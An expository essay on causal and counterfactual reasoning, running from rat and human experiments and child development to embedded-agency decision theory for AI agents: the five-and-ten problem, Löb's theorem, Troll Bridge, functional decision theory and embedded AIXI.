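The figures in *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) warrant some caution. The experiment started with 32 rats, but the analysis included only 23, because 5 had not learned to look for food after the light, and equipment failures lost the data for 4 more. The test of whether pressing mattered more for the tone than for the noise gave P = 0.05. If there were no such effect, a result at least this strong would still turn up about once in 20 experiments.

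Another experiment compared the original training with a *chain*, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar water. After chain training, the tone should predict sugar water whoever produces it, because it is now the first cause. But while the tone was sounding, the type of training had no detectable effect on how much it mattered who had produced the tone. The predicted pattern appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when sugar water was due for the rats trained on the chain. For the other rats, sugar water was due during the tone, so their causal knowledge should have affected their behavior then.

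Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal Reasoning" in Rats*, proposed a simpler explanation: a rat that has just pressed a lever is busy with it and so less likely to have its nose in the feeder. The researchers repeated both experiments and found that rats visited the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed more. Pressing also reduced visits during the direct signal for food, where the causal account predicts no reduction. For the tone, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

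Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011), in *Rational Rats*, replied that if pressing interfered with visiting the feeder, the rats that pressed most should have visited least. They found no such correlation in their own data or in those of Dwyer and colleagues. But Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, point out that some rats are more active than others. An active rat may press more and visit more, which would hide any interference between the two. This seems to answer the reply well, although it doesn't show that interference explains the original result.

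Dwyer and Burgess also accept that interference would not prove that rats cannot reason about causes. Someone who turns on a sprinkler in front of the house can't take in the washing at the back at the same moment, but may still understand that the wet windows are no longer a sign of rain. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler explanation because of the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it does.

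Neither explanation fits the finer measurements in Bowers and Timberlake (2018), *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*. Using 20 rats and sensors that recorded positions ten times a second, they again found fewer visits to the feeder during self-produced tones. But in the ten seconds before pressing, the rats that produced the tones had visited the feeder more than their partners had. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a hungry rat searches places where it has found food, then grabs something the size of prey, such as a lever. Visits to the feeder would therefore peak before a press and drop afterwards, regardless of the tone. The partners showed the same rise and fall around their own presses, which produced no tone.

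This explains the drop, but the experiment did not include the noise or the chain, so it doesn't explain why Blaisdell's rats responded differently to them. Bowers and Timberlake also question the logic of the original test. In the barometer problem, someone who can see that the pressure is normal learns nothing about the weather from the needle. Likewise, a rat that could see that the light was off should have ignored the tone, even if the rat had not produced the tone itself. Removing the bulb before the test, as Blaisdell and colleagues did in their chain experiments, weakens this objection.

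Three more experiments went against the causal account. In one, Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012, *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*) first taught rats that the lever could produce the tone. These rats had the best reason to discount a tone that followed a press, but pressing made no difference to how they responded. *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference in rats* offers some support for the causal account. Whether events had occurred together or one after another during training affected how rats responded to a sound they had produced, but not to one they had only heard.

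Blaisdell and Waldmann report finding the crucial pattern in several of their experiments, but Dwyer's group at Cardiff has not been able to reproduce it. It is therefore uncertain whether rats distinguish doing from seeing in this way. Even if they do, Blaisdell and Waldmann say, this would show only that rats behave as if they had a causal model, not what goes on in their minds.

### People's own choices

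In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), Sloman and Hagmayer proposed that people make deliberate decisions by carrying out "imaginary interventions" on a simplified causal model. This is nearly the third premise, stated as a claim about human psychology. Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments in support of it in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009).

One scenario used a statistic that men who help with housework are healthier. Some participants read that housework is good exercise. Others read that men who care about equality also tend to care about their health, so they do more housework and also eat better. Participants who read the exercise version were more willing to recommend housework as a way to get healthier, although the statistic was the same in both. People's choices therefore depended on the causal structure and not just on the correlation.

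This is good evidence that people use causal information to choose, but weaker evidence that they regard the choice itself as an intervention. An evidentialist could give the same advice using the tickle defence, since a man already knows how much he cares about equality.

A more direct test is to ask people what they infer about the causes of an event. In the barometer example, seeing a low needle raises the probability of low pressure from 0.30 to 0.89, but pushing the needle down leaves it at 0.30. According to Blaisdell and Waldmann, many studies have found that children and adults distinguish between these two kinds of inference.

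But people don't always treat their own choices as interventions. In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in cold water, then told them that a change in their tolerance after exercise was a sign of how healthy their hearts were. On the second attempt, students tended to change their tolerance in the direction that signalled a healthy heart, though most denied trying to. They were managing the news, in Lewis's phrase, since changing their tolerance could not make their hearts healthier.

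### Judging what made the difference

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues that people judge what caused a past event by imagining interventions. In his *counterfactual simulation model*, a person needs a mental model of the situation and must be able to change something in the mental model and simulate what follows. Someone planning an act could use all three, but judging a past event also requires holding fixed the other things that happened, so it calls for a retrospective counterfactual.

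Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To calculate the probability that A caused this, the model removes A, leaves everything else as it was, and simulates B's path several times. Each simulation includes small random disturbances, because people can't be sure where B would have gone. If B misses the gate in three simulations out of four, the probability that A caused it to go through is 75%.

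Across 18 animations, one group of people judged whether A caused B to go through the gate, and another group judged whether B would have missed without A. The correlation between their answers was 0.96. To check whether people were responding only to the visible collision, Gerstenberg and his colleagues made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. People said that A had prevented B from going through when B would otherwise have had a clear path, but not when an obstacle would have stopped it anyway.

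Eye movements suggest that people simulate the path B would have taken without A. When participants had to judge causes, or say what would have happened without A, roughly a quarter of their rapid eye movements landed near that path. The figure was 8% when they only had to judge whether B passed through the middle of the gate or how widely it missed. The researchers recorded these movements before the balls collided, when the path was still a prediction of what would happen if A did not hit B. People may therefore answer a question about the past with a simulation they began before they knew the outcome.

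The model also has to account for *how* a cause makes a difference. If A knocks B into a third ball, E, which then goes through the gate, people give B some credit even when A would have hit E anyway. In the model, B gets this credit because nudging B slightly would have changed exactly how E went in. But like other counterfactual accounts, the model does not easily explain judgments about backup causes. When one ball knocks E through the gate just before another ball would have, people give the first ball full credit, although E would have gone in without it.

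In a social version, a blue figure moves a block so that a red figure can reach a star in time. To judge how responsible blue was, people consider what red would have done without help, by working out the route red would have planned. They hold blue less responsible if red had another way through. Blue's intentions also matter, but simulating red's route shows how knowledge useful for planning one's own route can help someone judge a past event.

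In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, published in 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues used a problem that is less visual than the paths of balls. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. Each student then made 56 judgements. Some were about a mouse they knew little about, some were about how a particular mouse would have been if one of its hormones had been different, and some were about how far one hormone was present because of another.

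The models differ mainly in how they combine general knowledge with what happened. Suppose a household cooks bacon on half of all days and cooked it today. In the *extended structural model*, which Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed in 2015, a person imagining how today might have gone gives bacon a probability between 0.50 and 1. If she weights general knowledge and today's facts equally, the probability is 0.75. The two *samplers* produce similar intermediate values by starting from what happened and sampling a limited number of alternatives.

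| Model | Treatment of what actually happened | Average correlation with a student's judgements | Students it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended structural model | Mixes it with general expectations | 0.68 | 40% |
| Exogenous sampler | Starts from the background causes it implies | 0.68 | 29% |
| Counterfactual mutation sampler | Starts from the observed hormones | 0.61 | 10% |
| Baseline | Ignores it | 0.57 | 21% |

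Each model had to fit a student's predictions, counterfactual judgements and judgements of responsibility with the same causal strengths. The success of the top two models suggests that people use the same causal knowledge for all three. But the models leave much of the variation between students unexplained, and about a fifth of the students answered as if the particular mouse did not matter.

The study did not test Gerstenberg's model. Its questions were about what would be likely if a hormone "had been observed to be absent", which allows backtracking from the hormone to its causes. The third premise requires a different kind of counterfactual. The students also made no decisions, so the link to choice depends on combining these results with those of Hagmayer and Sloman. Adults use causal structure when they choose and seem to use it again when they look back, which makes it plausible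 that both draw on shared knowledge.

### Imagined scenes and possible paths

It is harder to establish whether the brain does both jobs in the same way. Much of the evidence concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with amnesia caused by hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach. Four gave fragmentary descriptions with little detail. The fifth did as well as healthy people, perhaps because some of his hippocampus still worked. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that their own patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events normally, so researchers dispute how much such damage impairs imagination.

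Even if hippocampal damage impairs scene-building, it may leave counterfactual reasoning largely intact. In 2014 Sinéad Mullally and Eleanor Maguire gave patients with such damage two tasks on how events could have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, though they tended to avoid alternatives that required picturing a spatial layout. This is a problem for a strong version of the shared mechanism claim, because people seem able to work out how things might have been without being able to build a rich scene of it.

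Recordings from rats also connect the hippocampus with choice. Many of its cells fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can work out from the firing which place the brain is representing. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when rats paused at a junction in a maze, the firing represented places ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. In 2020 Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that the firing could alternate between representing two possible paths about eight times a second.

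These rats were representing places where they were not, including on paths they would not take. We would expect this of an animal that compares options before choosing, but it does not show that the rat evaluates the paths or that the activity determines its choice. To show this, researchers would have to interfere with the activity for one path and see whether the choice changed as predicted. The activity also need not come from a causal model, because a rat could be replaying routes it has already walked. The evidence so far supports some overlap between imagining scenes and thinking about routes, at least where both involve space, but not Pearl's broader suggestion that the same mental machinery handles acts and all other counterfactual conditions.

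### What children can do before they reason about the past

In 2012 Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues looked for a link between pretend play and counterfactual reasoning. They showed three- and four-year-olds a machine that played "Happy Birthday" when someone put a block called a zando on it, but not with another kind of block. They asked the children what would happen if the zando were not a zando. Later, with the real machine gone, the children pretended that a plain box was the machine and one of two other blocks was the zando. Children who did better on the counterfactual questions were more likely to pretend that only the pretend zando made music, and age did not explain the link.

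This fits the idea that pretending is a way of working out what would follow from something untrue. But a child could answer the question just by knowing that blocks other than zandos don't make music, without thinking about how this event might have gone. Gerstenberg argues that several early reports of counterfactual reasoning, in children as young as two, were false positives of this kind. A convincing test needs a question that children would get wrong if they relied on a general rule.

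Eva Rafetseder, Josef Perner and colleagues used such questions. If a child walks across a clean floor in muddy shoes, a three-year-old can often say that the floor would have stayed clean if the child had taken the shoes off, because it is enough to know that clean feet don't dirty floors. If two children cross the floor in muddy shoes, it would still have been dirty if only one of them had taken their shoes off, but many young children say it would have been clean. In 2013 Rafetseder, Perner and a colleague concluded that some children do not reason reliably about such cases before the age of 12. Gerstenberg cites other studies in which children got similar questions right by 6 or 7, and notes that the wording of counterfactual questions is itself difficult for children.

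On either estimate, most children pretend and make simple plans years before they pass these tests, so the claim of shared development is false for strict retrospective reasoning. It may still hold for pretending and prospective counterfactuals, although young children also have trouble with some questions about the future.

In 2006 Sarah Beck and colleagues sent a toy mouse down a slide that split into two branches. Children aged three and four could often say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way, but they found it harder to prepare for both possibilities by putting a mat under each exit beforehand. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf found something similar in 2016 with a forked tube. Most four-year-olds held a hand under each exit to catch a falling object, while two-year-olds and great apes usually covered only one.

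Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in 2020 that children under about four simulate a single outcome and then treat it as a fact. Suppose an adult hides one sticker in a cup by itself and another in one of a pair of cups. The cup by itself is the only sure choice. But a child who imagines the second sticker in the left-hand cup of the pair, and treats this guess as a fact, will think there are two sure choices and pick between them at random. Three-year-olds choose the single cup only somewhat more than half the time, as this account predicts. They could also be enjoying the gamble or losing track of the stickers, so the result does not prove the account.

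Even if Leahy and Carey are right, such a child could still compare options. She could imagine that the left-hand cup holds a sticker and another cup is empty, and then choose the left-hand one. This takes only one predicted outcome per act, whereas the forked tube has two possible outcomes that she does not control. The first two premises of the argument require an agent to consider different acts, and a three-year-old may be able to do that before she understands that the *same* act could turn out in more than one way. She would then choose by imagining consequences, but without the probabilities used in the expected utility formula.

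## Specifying an agent that reasons about its own action, from 2009

A three-year-old can imagine reaching for a cup without knowing how she imagines it, but someone building an agent that chooses has to write down the procedure for choosing, including exactly what the agent supposes when it considers an act it will not perform.

In 2009 the AI researcher Anna Salamon explained why it is difficult to specify an agent that reasons about its own action. People and chess programs list what they *could* do, estimate what *would* follow from each act, and take the act with the best estimate, whereas thermostats, rivers and evolution change the world without considering alternatives. But a chess program is deterministic, so only one move is possible given its code and the position on the board. When it estimates the consequences of any other move, it is reasoning about something that cannot happen,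 and its designer has to decide which other facts should change along with the move. With a bad rule, the program might conclude that if it moved its bishop, the laws of physics would have failed.

One reply is that the other moves are still options in the sense of the first premise, because the program does not know its choice while it is calculating. This reply works well for chess, where the rules determine the position after each move, whoever makes it. It works less well for an agent that can read its own code and might find out what it will do before it finishes choosing.

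### Which variable to set

Pearl's method gives "would" a precise meaning once someone has specified a causal model and a variable to set. Salamon described three variables that could represent an agent's choice.

The obvious thing to set is the act itself. This leaves everything earlier unchanged, including the agent's own makeup, and gives causal decision theory. A second option is to set the agent's circuitry, meaning whatever physically turns its inputs into acts. This changes the act and anything else the circuitry affects, such as the forecast of a predictor who has scanned it. The last option, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, is to set the result of the computation that the circuitry carries out. This changes every act and forecast, on any machine, that depends on that computation. Similarly, two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8 because they carry out the same multiplication,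 although neither affects the other.

Suppose a manufacturer installs the same program on two machines from one disk, and the machines play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each machine's only goal is to maximize its own points.

If a machine sets its act, the other machine's move doesn't change. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the machine defects. Setting its circuitry gives the same answer, because its circuitry has no effect on the other machine. But if it sets the result of the computation, both moves change together. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates.

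Now suppose the manufacturer built the second machine by scanning the first. The first machine's circuitry then affects the second's, so a machine that sets its circuitry will cooperate too.

| What the first machine sets | Both programs came from one disk | The second machine is a copy of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Defect | Defect |
| Its circuitry | Defect | Cooperate |
| The result of its computation | Cooperate | Cooperate |

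Newcomb's problem resembles the right-hand column, with a predictor in place of the second machine. The surgery on the model is the same in every row, so the disagreement is about what the agent should count as its choice. Setting the result of a computation is the strangest of these suppositions, because the result is a mathematical fact and nobody can intervene on it the way an engineer could rewire a circuit.

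### Five dollars or ten

Choosing a variable is not enough if the agent can reason about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into results and look for the best input. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, part of the world she is trying to change. Her decision is a fact about that world, and if she knows enough, she may be able to predict it like any other fact.

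In the main example, the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent already knows it will take the $5, probabilities conditional on taking the $10 are undefined, as they were for the smoker who could predict her own choice. An agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities gets an answer, but it can be wrong.

Suppose the agent knows its own program and knows that each bill is worth its face value. The program is:

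1. Search for a long but limited time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. If the search finds no such proof, take the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". If the agent can prove P within the time limit, it takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0, even though the $10 bill is worth more. Taking the $5 makes both halves of P true. The first half is true because the agent gets 5. The second is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in formal logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

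This reasoning shows only that *if* P is provable, then P is true. To prove P itself, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every P. Yet the system can prove that implication only for statements it can prove anyway.

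The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S, constructed to mean "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both S and that S is provable, and together these give a proof of P. By assumption, the system also proves that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. Therefore, if S is provable, then P, which is what S means. This reasoning can be formalized within the system, so the system proves S. It then also proves that S is provable, and P follows.

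The agent knows its own program, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and if the search is long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the statement it proved is true only because it rejects the $10. More reasoning would not change the agent's choice, because P is true of this agent.

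The result depends partly on the program's bias, since it takes the $5 as soon as it finds a proof in favour but takes the $10 only by default. A fairer program would accept any proof about both bills and then take the better one. It would soon find the short, non-spurious proof that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and do not get much longer as the world gets harder to predict. In a complicated enough world, the fairer program would find a spurious proof first.

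Limited computing power does not remove the danger, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for systems with limited resources. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves this version and uses it to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two programs looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. If "both cooperate" is provable, both find proofs and cooperate. So by Löb's theorem "both cooperate" is provable, and they do. Here the programs reach a good outcome through the same theorem that leads one agent to lose $5.

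The five-and-ten problem comes from the meaning of "if". The second premise of the argument concerns what would follow from taking the $10, but the agent uses the "if" of formal logic, which makes any statement with a false condition true. A person who knows that she will take the $10 can still see that taking the $5 would leave her with $5, though she may think that she would have to be blind to take it. Demski and Garrabrant think that nobody yet understands how people do this well enough to formalise it.

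### Keeping the agent from knowing too soon

One fix is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what the $10 bill is worth by taking it. The agent must not be able to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those trials as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But a random act can have different consequences from the same act done on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a rare random theft, or may see no point in punishing it. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire the agent.

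Being slightly unsure of its own action does not help the agent either. Suppose it almost always goes left, and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the other effects of damaged circuits if it goes right, so it goes left. Schwarz's man at the cliff edge had a similar problem when he supposed that a glitch in his brain had taken him there.

Another repair is the *chicken rule*. If the agent proves that it will not take some act, it takes that act immediately. The act would contradict the proof, so an agent with consistent logic never has to apply the rule and cannot prove in advance what it will not do. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove that taking the $10 brings 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 brings 0, it would have proved that it does not take the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10. An agent with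 consistent logic therefore never finds the spurious proof. The rule turns something like Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction into a design requirement.

A designer could also withhold the agent's source code from the system that searches for proofs, as a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes. The system then cannot derive that proving P would lead the agent to take the $5, so the argument cannot begin. But this again separates the decision from the rest of the world, which makes the agent like Alexei rather than Emmy.

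*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes more selective forgetting, in which the agent ignores only the information that would reveal its choice. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and otherwise takes the $10. On average it gets 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. No value of p contradicts what the agent still knows, so it can compare the values safely.

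The hard part is deciding what the agent should forget. In an example adapted from the post, taking the $5 leads to a second choice between nothing and $10 million, while taking the $10 leads to a second choice between $1,000 and $2,000. An agent that has forgotten that it prefers more money cannot predict its second choice, so it cannot evaluate the first. The post recommends comparing complete plans that cover every choice, but leaves the general question of what to forget to future work.

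### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself makes an agent choose badly. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10.

The agent calculates the expected value of each route and takes the better one, choosing the stream if they are equal. It is certain of whatever it can prove, and gives probability zero only to what it can disprove. It also follows a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero. That would happen only if its logic were inconsistent, which is also the only case in which the troll blows up the bridge. An agent that thinks its logic is probably consistent should therefore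 cross.

But let Q be "if I cross, I get −10". Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses. Because the agent is certain of Q, it expects −10 from crossing and would prefer the stream. So it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This shows that if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem Q is provable, so the agent is certain that it would get −10 from crossing and wades through the stream.

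The agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point instead of 10, although even a one-in-a-million chance of a safe passage would then make crossing worthwhile, so its refusal does not come from weighing a risk.

Conditional and counterfactual reasoning give different answers here. An agent that reasons conditionally adds "I cross" to what it knows and asks what else must be true. Crossing would be a sign that its logic is faulty, and faulty logic leads to an explosion. The evidentialist smoker reasoned in the same way when she gave up smoking, which was harmless, because it was a sign of a dangerous gene. A counterfactual reasoner would treat the consistency of its logic as fixed, since crossing a bridge cannot change it. If it thought there was a 1% chance of inconsistency, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it would cross.

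One reader did not find the conditional reasoning absurd, and restated it for an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. To cross, such an agent would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel proved that only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. So the agent seems right to stay off the bridge. Demski grants that this is not obviously wrong, but objects to assuming one's own insanity before working out the consequences of an act. A chess player who did this might think, "I'd have to be mad to make that move, so I would play the rest of the game badly", and reject a good move only because she was not going to make it.

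Experience does not protect the agent, because one kind of learning agent could cross safely many times and still stop when it found the proof. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about itself, will keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well. This simple learner does better here than an agent that understands its own program, although the troll could punish exploration to keep it from learning.

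Demski uses the example to test theories of what "if I did this" should mean for an agent, without claiming that such situations are common. The example also leaves designers with a dilemma, because the chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs but makes them vulnerable to the troll.

### Supposing that an algorithm gives a different answer

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, develops the idea of setting the result of a computation. As Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, presents it, the value of an option a is

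FDT(a) = Σ P(s ‖ δ recommends a) · V(a, s), summed over all states s,

where δ is the agent's decision algorithm, V(a, s) is how much the agent values doing a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would hold if X were true. Causal decision theory uses the same formula with "the agent does a" in place of "δ recommends a".

Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast depends on what the algorithm recommends. It also recommends that the smoker smoke, because whether he has the gene does not depend on what the algorithm recommends. Its supporters think it handles another case better than causal decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, at a place that a reliable book has already named. He can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and be up all night. Under causal decision theory,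 fleeing looks better the more confident he is that he will stay, and staying looks better the more confident he is that he will flee, so he gets no stable advice. Functional decision theory recommends staying, since the book would have named whichever city his algorithm recommended.

Kocurek, who prefers causal decision theory, mentions a less attractive implication of functional decision theory. Under functional decision theory, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and it can see the million.

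He is more concerned with the supposition in the formula. An algorithm's recommendation in a given situation is a mathematical fact. If δ recommends taking both boxes, it is as impossible for δ to recommend one box as for 7 × 8 to be 54. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible condition a *counterpossible*. In Lewis's theory, every counterpossible is trivially true, because its condition holds in no possible world. "If δ recommended one box, I would be rich" and "If δ recommended one box, I would be poor" would both be true, so neither could guide a choice. The theory's supporters admit that they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

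Kocurek argues that most agents can reason about their own algorithm without supposing anything impossible. A shop assistant might think, "If the formula in this till gave a lower total, we would sell more." If she means the particular formula in the till, which adds 20% tax, she is supposing something impossible. But she could also mean whatever formula the till uses, and the till could have used another. An agent can likewise suppose that its algorithm, whichever that is, recommends one box. People rarely know which algorithm they follow, and Kocurek thinks this second reading is arguably enough to give the theory's verdicts. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly recommends imagining a slightly different function instead of the same function with a different output.

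An agent can't use this solution if it knows its source code and is certain that it would be running that code whatever the code recommended. Such an agent does have to suppose the impossible, and functional decision theory was meant for artificial agents that might be in this position. Schwarz worried that their probabilities would be inconsistent. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, then A and not-A each have probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1.

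Kocurek answers that "not" can have two meanings here. The rule about adding up to 1 uses the theorist's "not", while the agent may use the word differently within its supposition. He suggests treating every impossible supposition as a change in how one interprets words or symbols. To suppose that 7 × 8 is 54, a person considers readings of the symbols that make this true and checks what else is true under them.

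This makes the supposition coherent but does not determine what follows from it. An agent facing Newcomb's problem needs to conclude that if its algorithm recommended one box, the predictor would have foreseen this, but the bank would still add up its money correctly. Kocurek concedes that the reasonable reinterpretations depend on the context. Researchers have methods for discovering causes, but none for discovering what depends on a mathematical fact in this sense. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn which dependencies serve them best.

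### Agents that predict themselves

Recent models of embedded agents mostly avoid impossible suppositions by using probabilities. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates these weights from its observations and chooses acts with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei, it models how the world responds to its acts but not where the acts come from. No computer could run AIXI, so the environments it considers cannot contain AIXI itself or another agent like it.

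Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to embed AIXI in its world. Their *joint AIXI* predicts its acts and observations as a single sequence. Researchers had generally assumed, but not proved, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never fully learns even the very simple rule that the reward always equals the act. But no computer program could generate these sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce them itself. If its predictions are also adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment that a computer can simulate. Whether the same holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

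A deeper difficulty is that a Bayesian learner's predictions are only sure to become accurate if the truth is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. An embedded agent therefore needs a hypothesis that correctly describes a world containing itself. But adding a hypothesis can change how the agent behaves, which may make the new hypothesis false. In 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, found a solution using *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

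*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making each of the agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, so it can learn about similar agents from its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, and they construct sets of hypotheses that do. This solves the problem of infinite regress, in which each agent must predict what the other predicts about it.

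The agent evaluates an act using ordinary conditional probability. Meulemans and colleagues considered using do(act) instead, but preferred conditional probability because it allows similar agents to cooperate and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. Their agent fits the first two premises of the argument, since its model includes its own acts and it compares acts it will not perform, but it doesn't fit the third, since it never treats an act as an intervention.

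To avoid dividing by zero, they require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning the agent must give every possible history a nonzero probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough.

Suppose one of the two machines in the prisoner's dilemma assigns probability 49.5% to a universe where both cooperate, 49.5% to one where both defect, and 1% to one where each tosses a fair coin. Given that it cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.995, so cooperating is worth 1.99. Given that it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.005, so defecting is worth 1.01. It therefore cooperates. If it used do(act) instead, the other would cooperate with probability 0.5 either way, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2.

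But suppose the machine starts out 99% confident that both will defect, and gives the remaining 1% to the random universe. If it cooperated, it would conclude that it was in the random universe, where the other machine cooperates half the time, so it values cooperating at 1. It values defecting at about 1.005, so it defects, as it expected. The machine never divides by zero, but its estimate for cooperating comes entirely from a universe where it acts at random, much as the agent in the cosmic-ray example could only imagine going right if its circuits were damaged. If both machines run the same program, cooperating would actually have come with a reward of 2.

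The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns predictions of what actually happens, and this machine never cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in games generally, their agents come to behave nearly optimally *according to their own beliefs*. Proving that this behaviour is also optimal given how similar the agents really are requires further conditions.

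## Are counterfactuals real, constructed or dispensable? A debate since 2009

If a chess program's code and the position on the board determine its move, it is unclear in what sense the program could make a different one. Salamon raised this in 2009 as a problem for designers, who have to decide what a program should suppose about moves it won't make, but it is also a problem about counterfactuals in general.

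Suppose a chess program playing White compares two moves. Its queen can take a pawn, but a second black pawn defends the first and could recapture. Counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, the program scores the capture at −8. It scores a quiet rook move at 0, so it plays that. The program is deterministic, so it would play the rook move every time it faced this position. Yet its reason for rejecting the capture is something like "If White took the pawn, it would lose its queen." People disagree about what makes this counterfactual true, and some think an agent could do without counterfactuals.

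### Open at one level, settled at another

The philosophers Jenann Ismael and Christian List hold that options are open at the level at which we describe agents and causes, even if everything is determined at the level of physics. Ismael stresses that a causal model describes only part of the world and leaves open how some of its variables are set. List argues that a description of an agent leaves out most of the physical detail, so many physical states fit the same description and can lead to different acts.

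A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 post by a writer called shminux on the online forum LessWrong, put a similar idea formally. Let l be the complete physical state of the computer, and t(l) its state once it has moved. Let f(l) be the chess position that the state l represents, and T(h) the set of positions that legal moves can reach from position h. The two descriptions are compatible if, for every l,

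f(t(l)) ∈ T(f(l)).

The move the machine physically makes must be one the rules allow. T includes both the capture and the rook move, while t produces only one of them. In the same position, a program that valued pawns more than queens could take the pawn.

shminux accepted this as a useful way of describing a system at two levels, but denied that several moves could follow from the *same* physical state. The commenter agreed. So on this view the capture is possible for a machine in this position, but not for this machine exactly as it is.

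Even a falling die has that kind of possibility. If we describe it only as a die, it has six possible outcomes, but nobody thinks it chooses among them. List therefore also requires that a free agent have intentions and that these cause its acts. What is possible also depends on the level of description. If we add the program's scoring rule to our description of the position, only the rook move remains possible. List would say that this is no longer the level at which we explain what agents do, but programmers looking for a bug regularly explain moves by the scoring rule.

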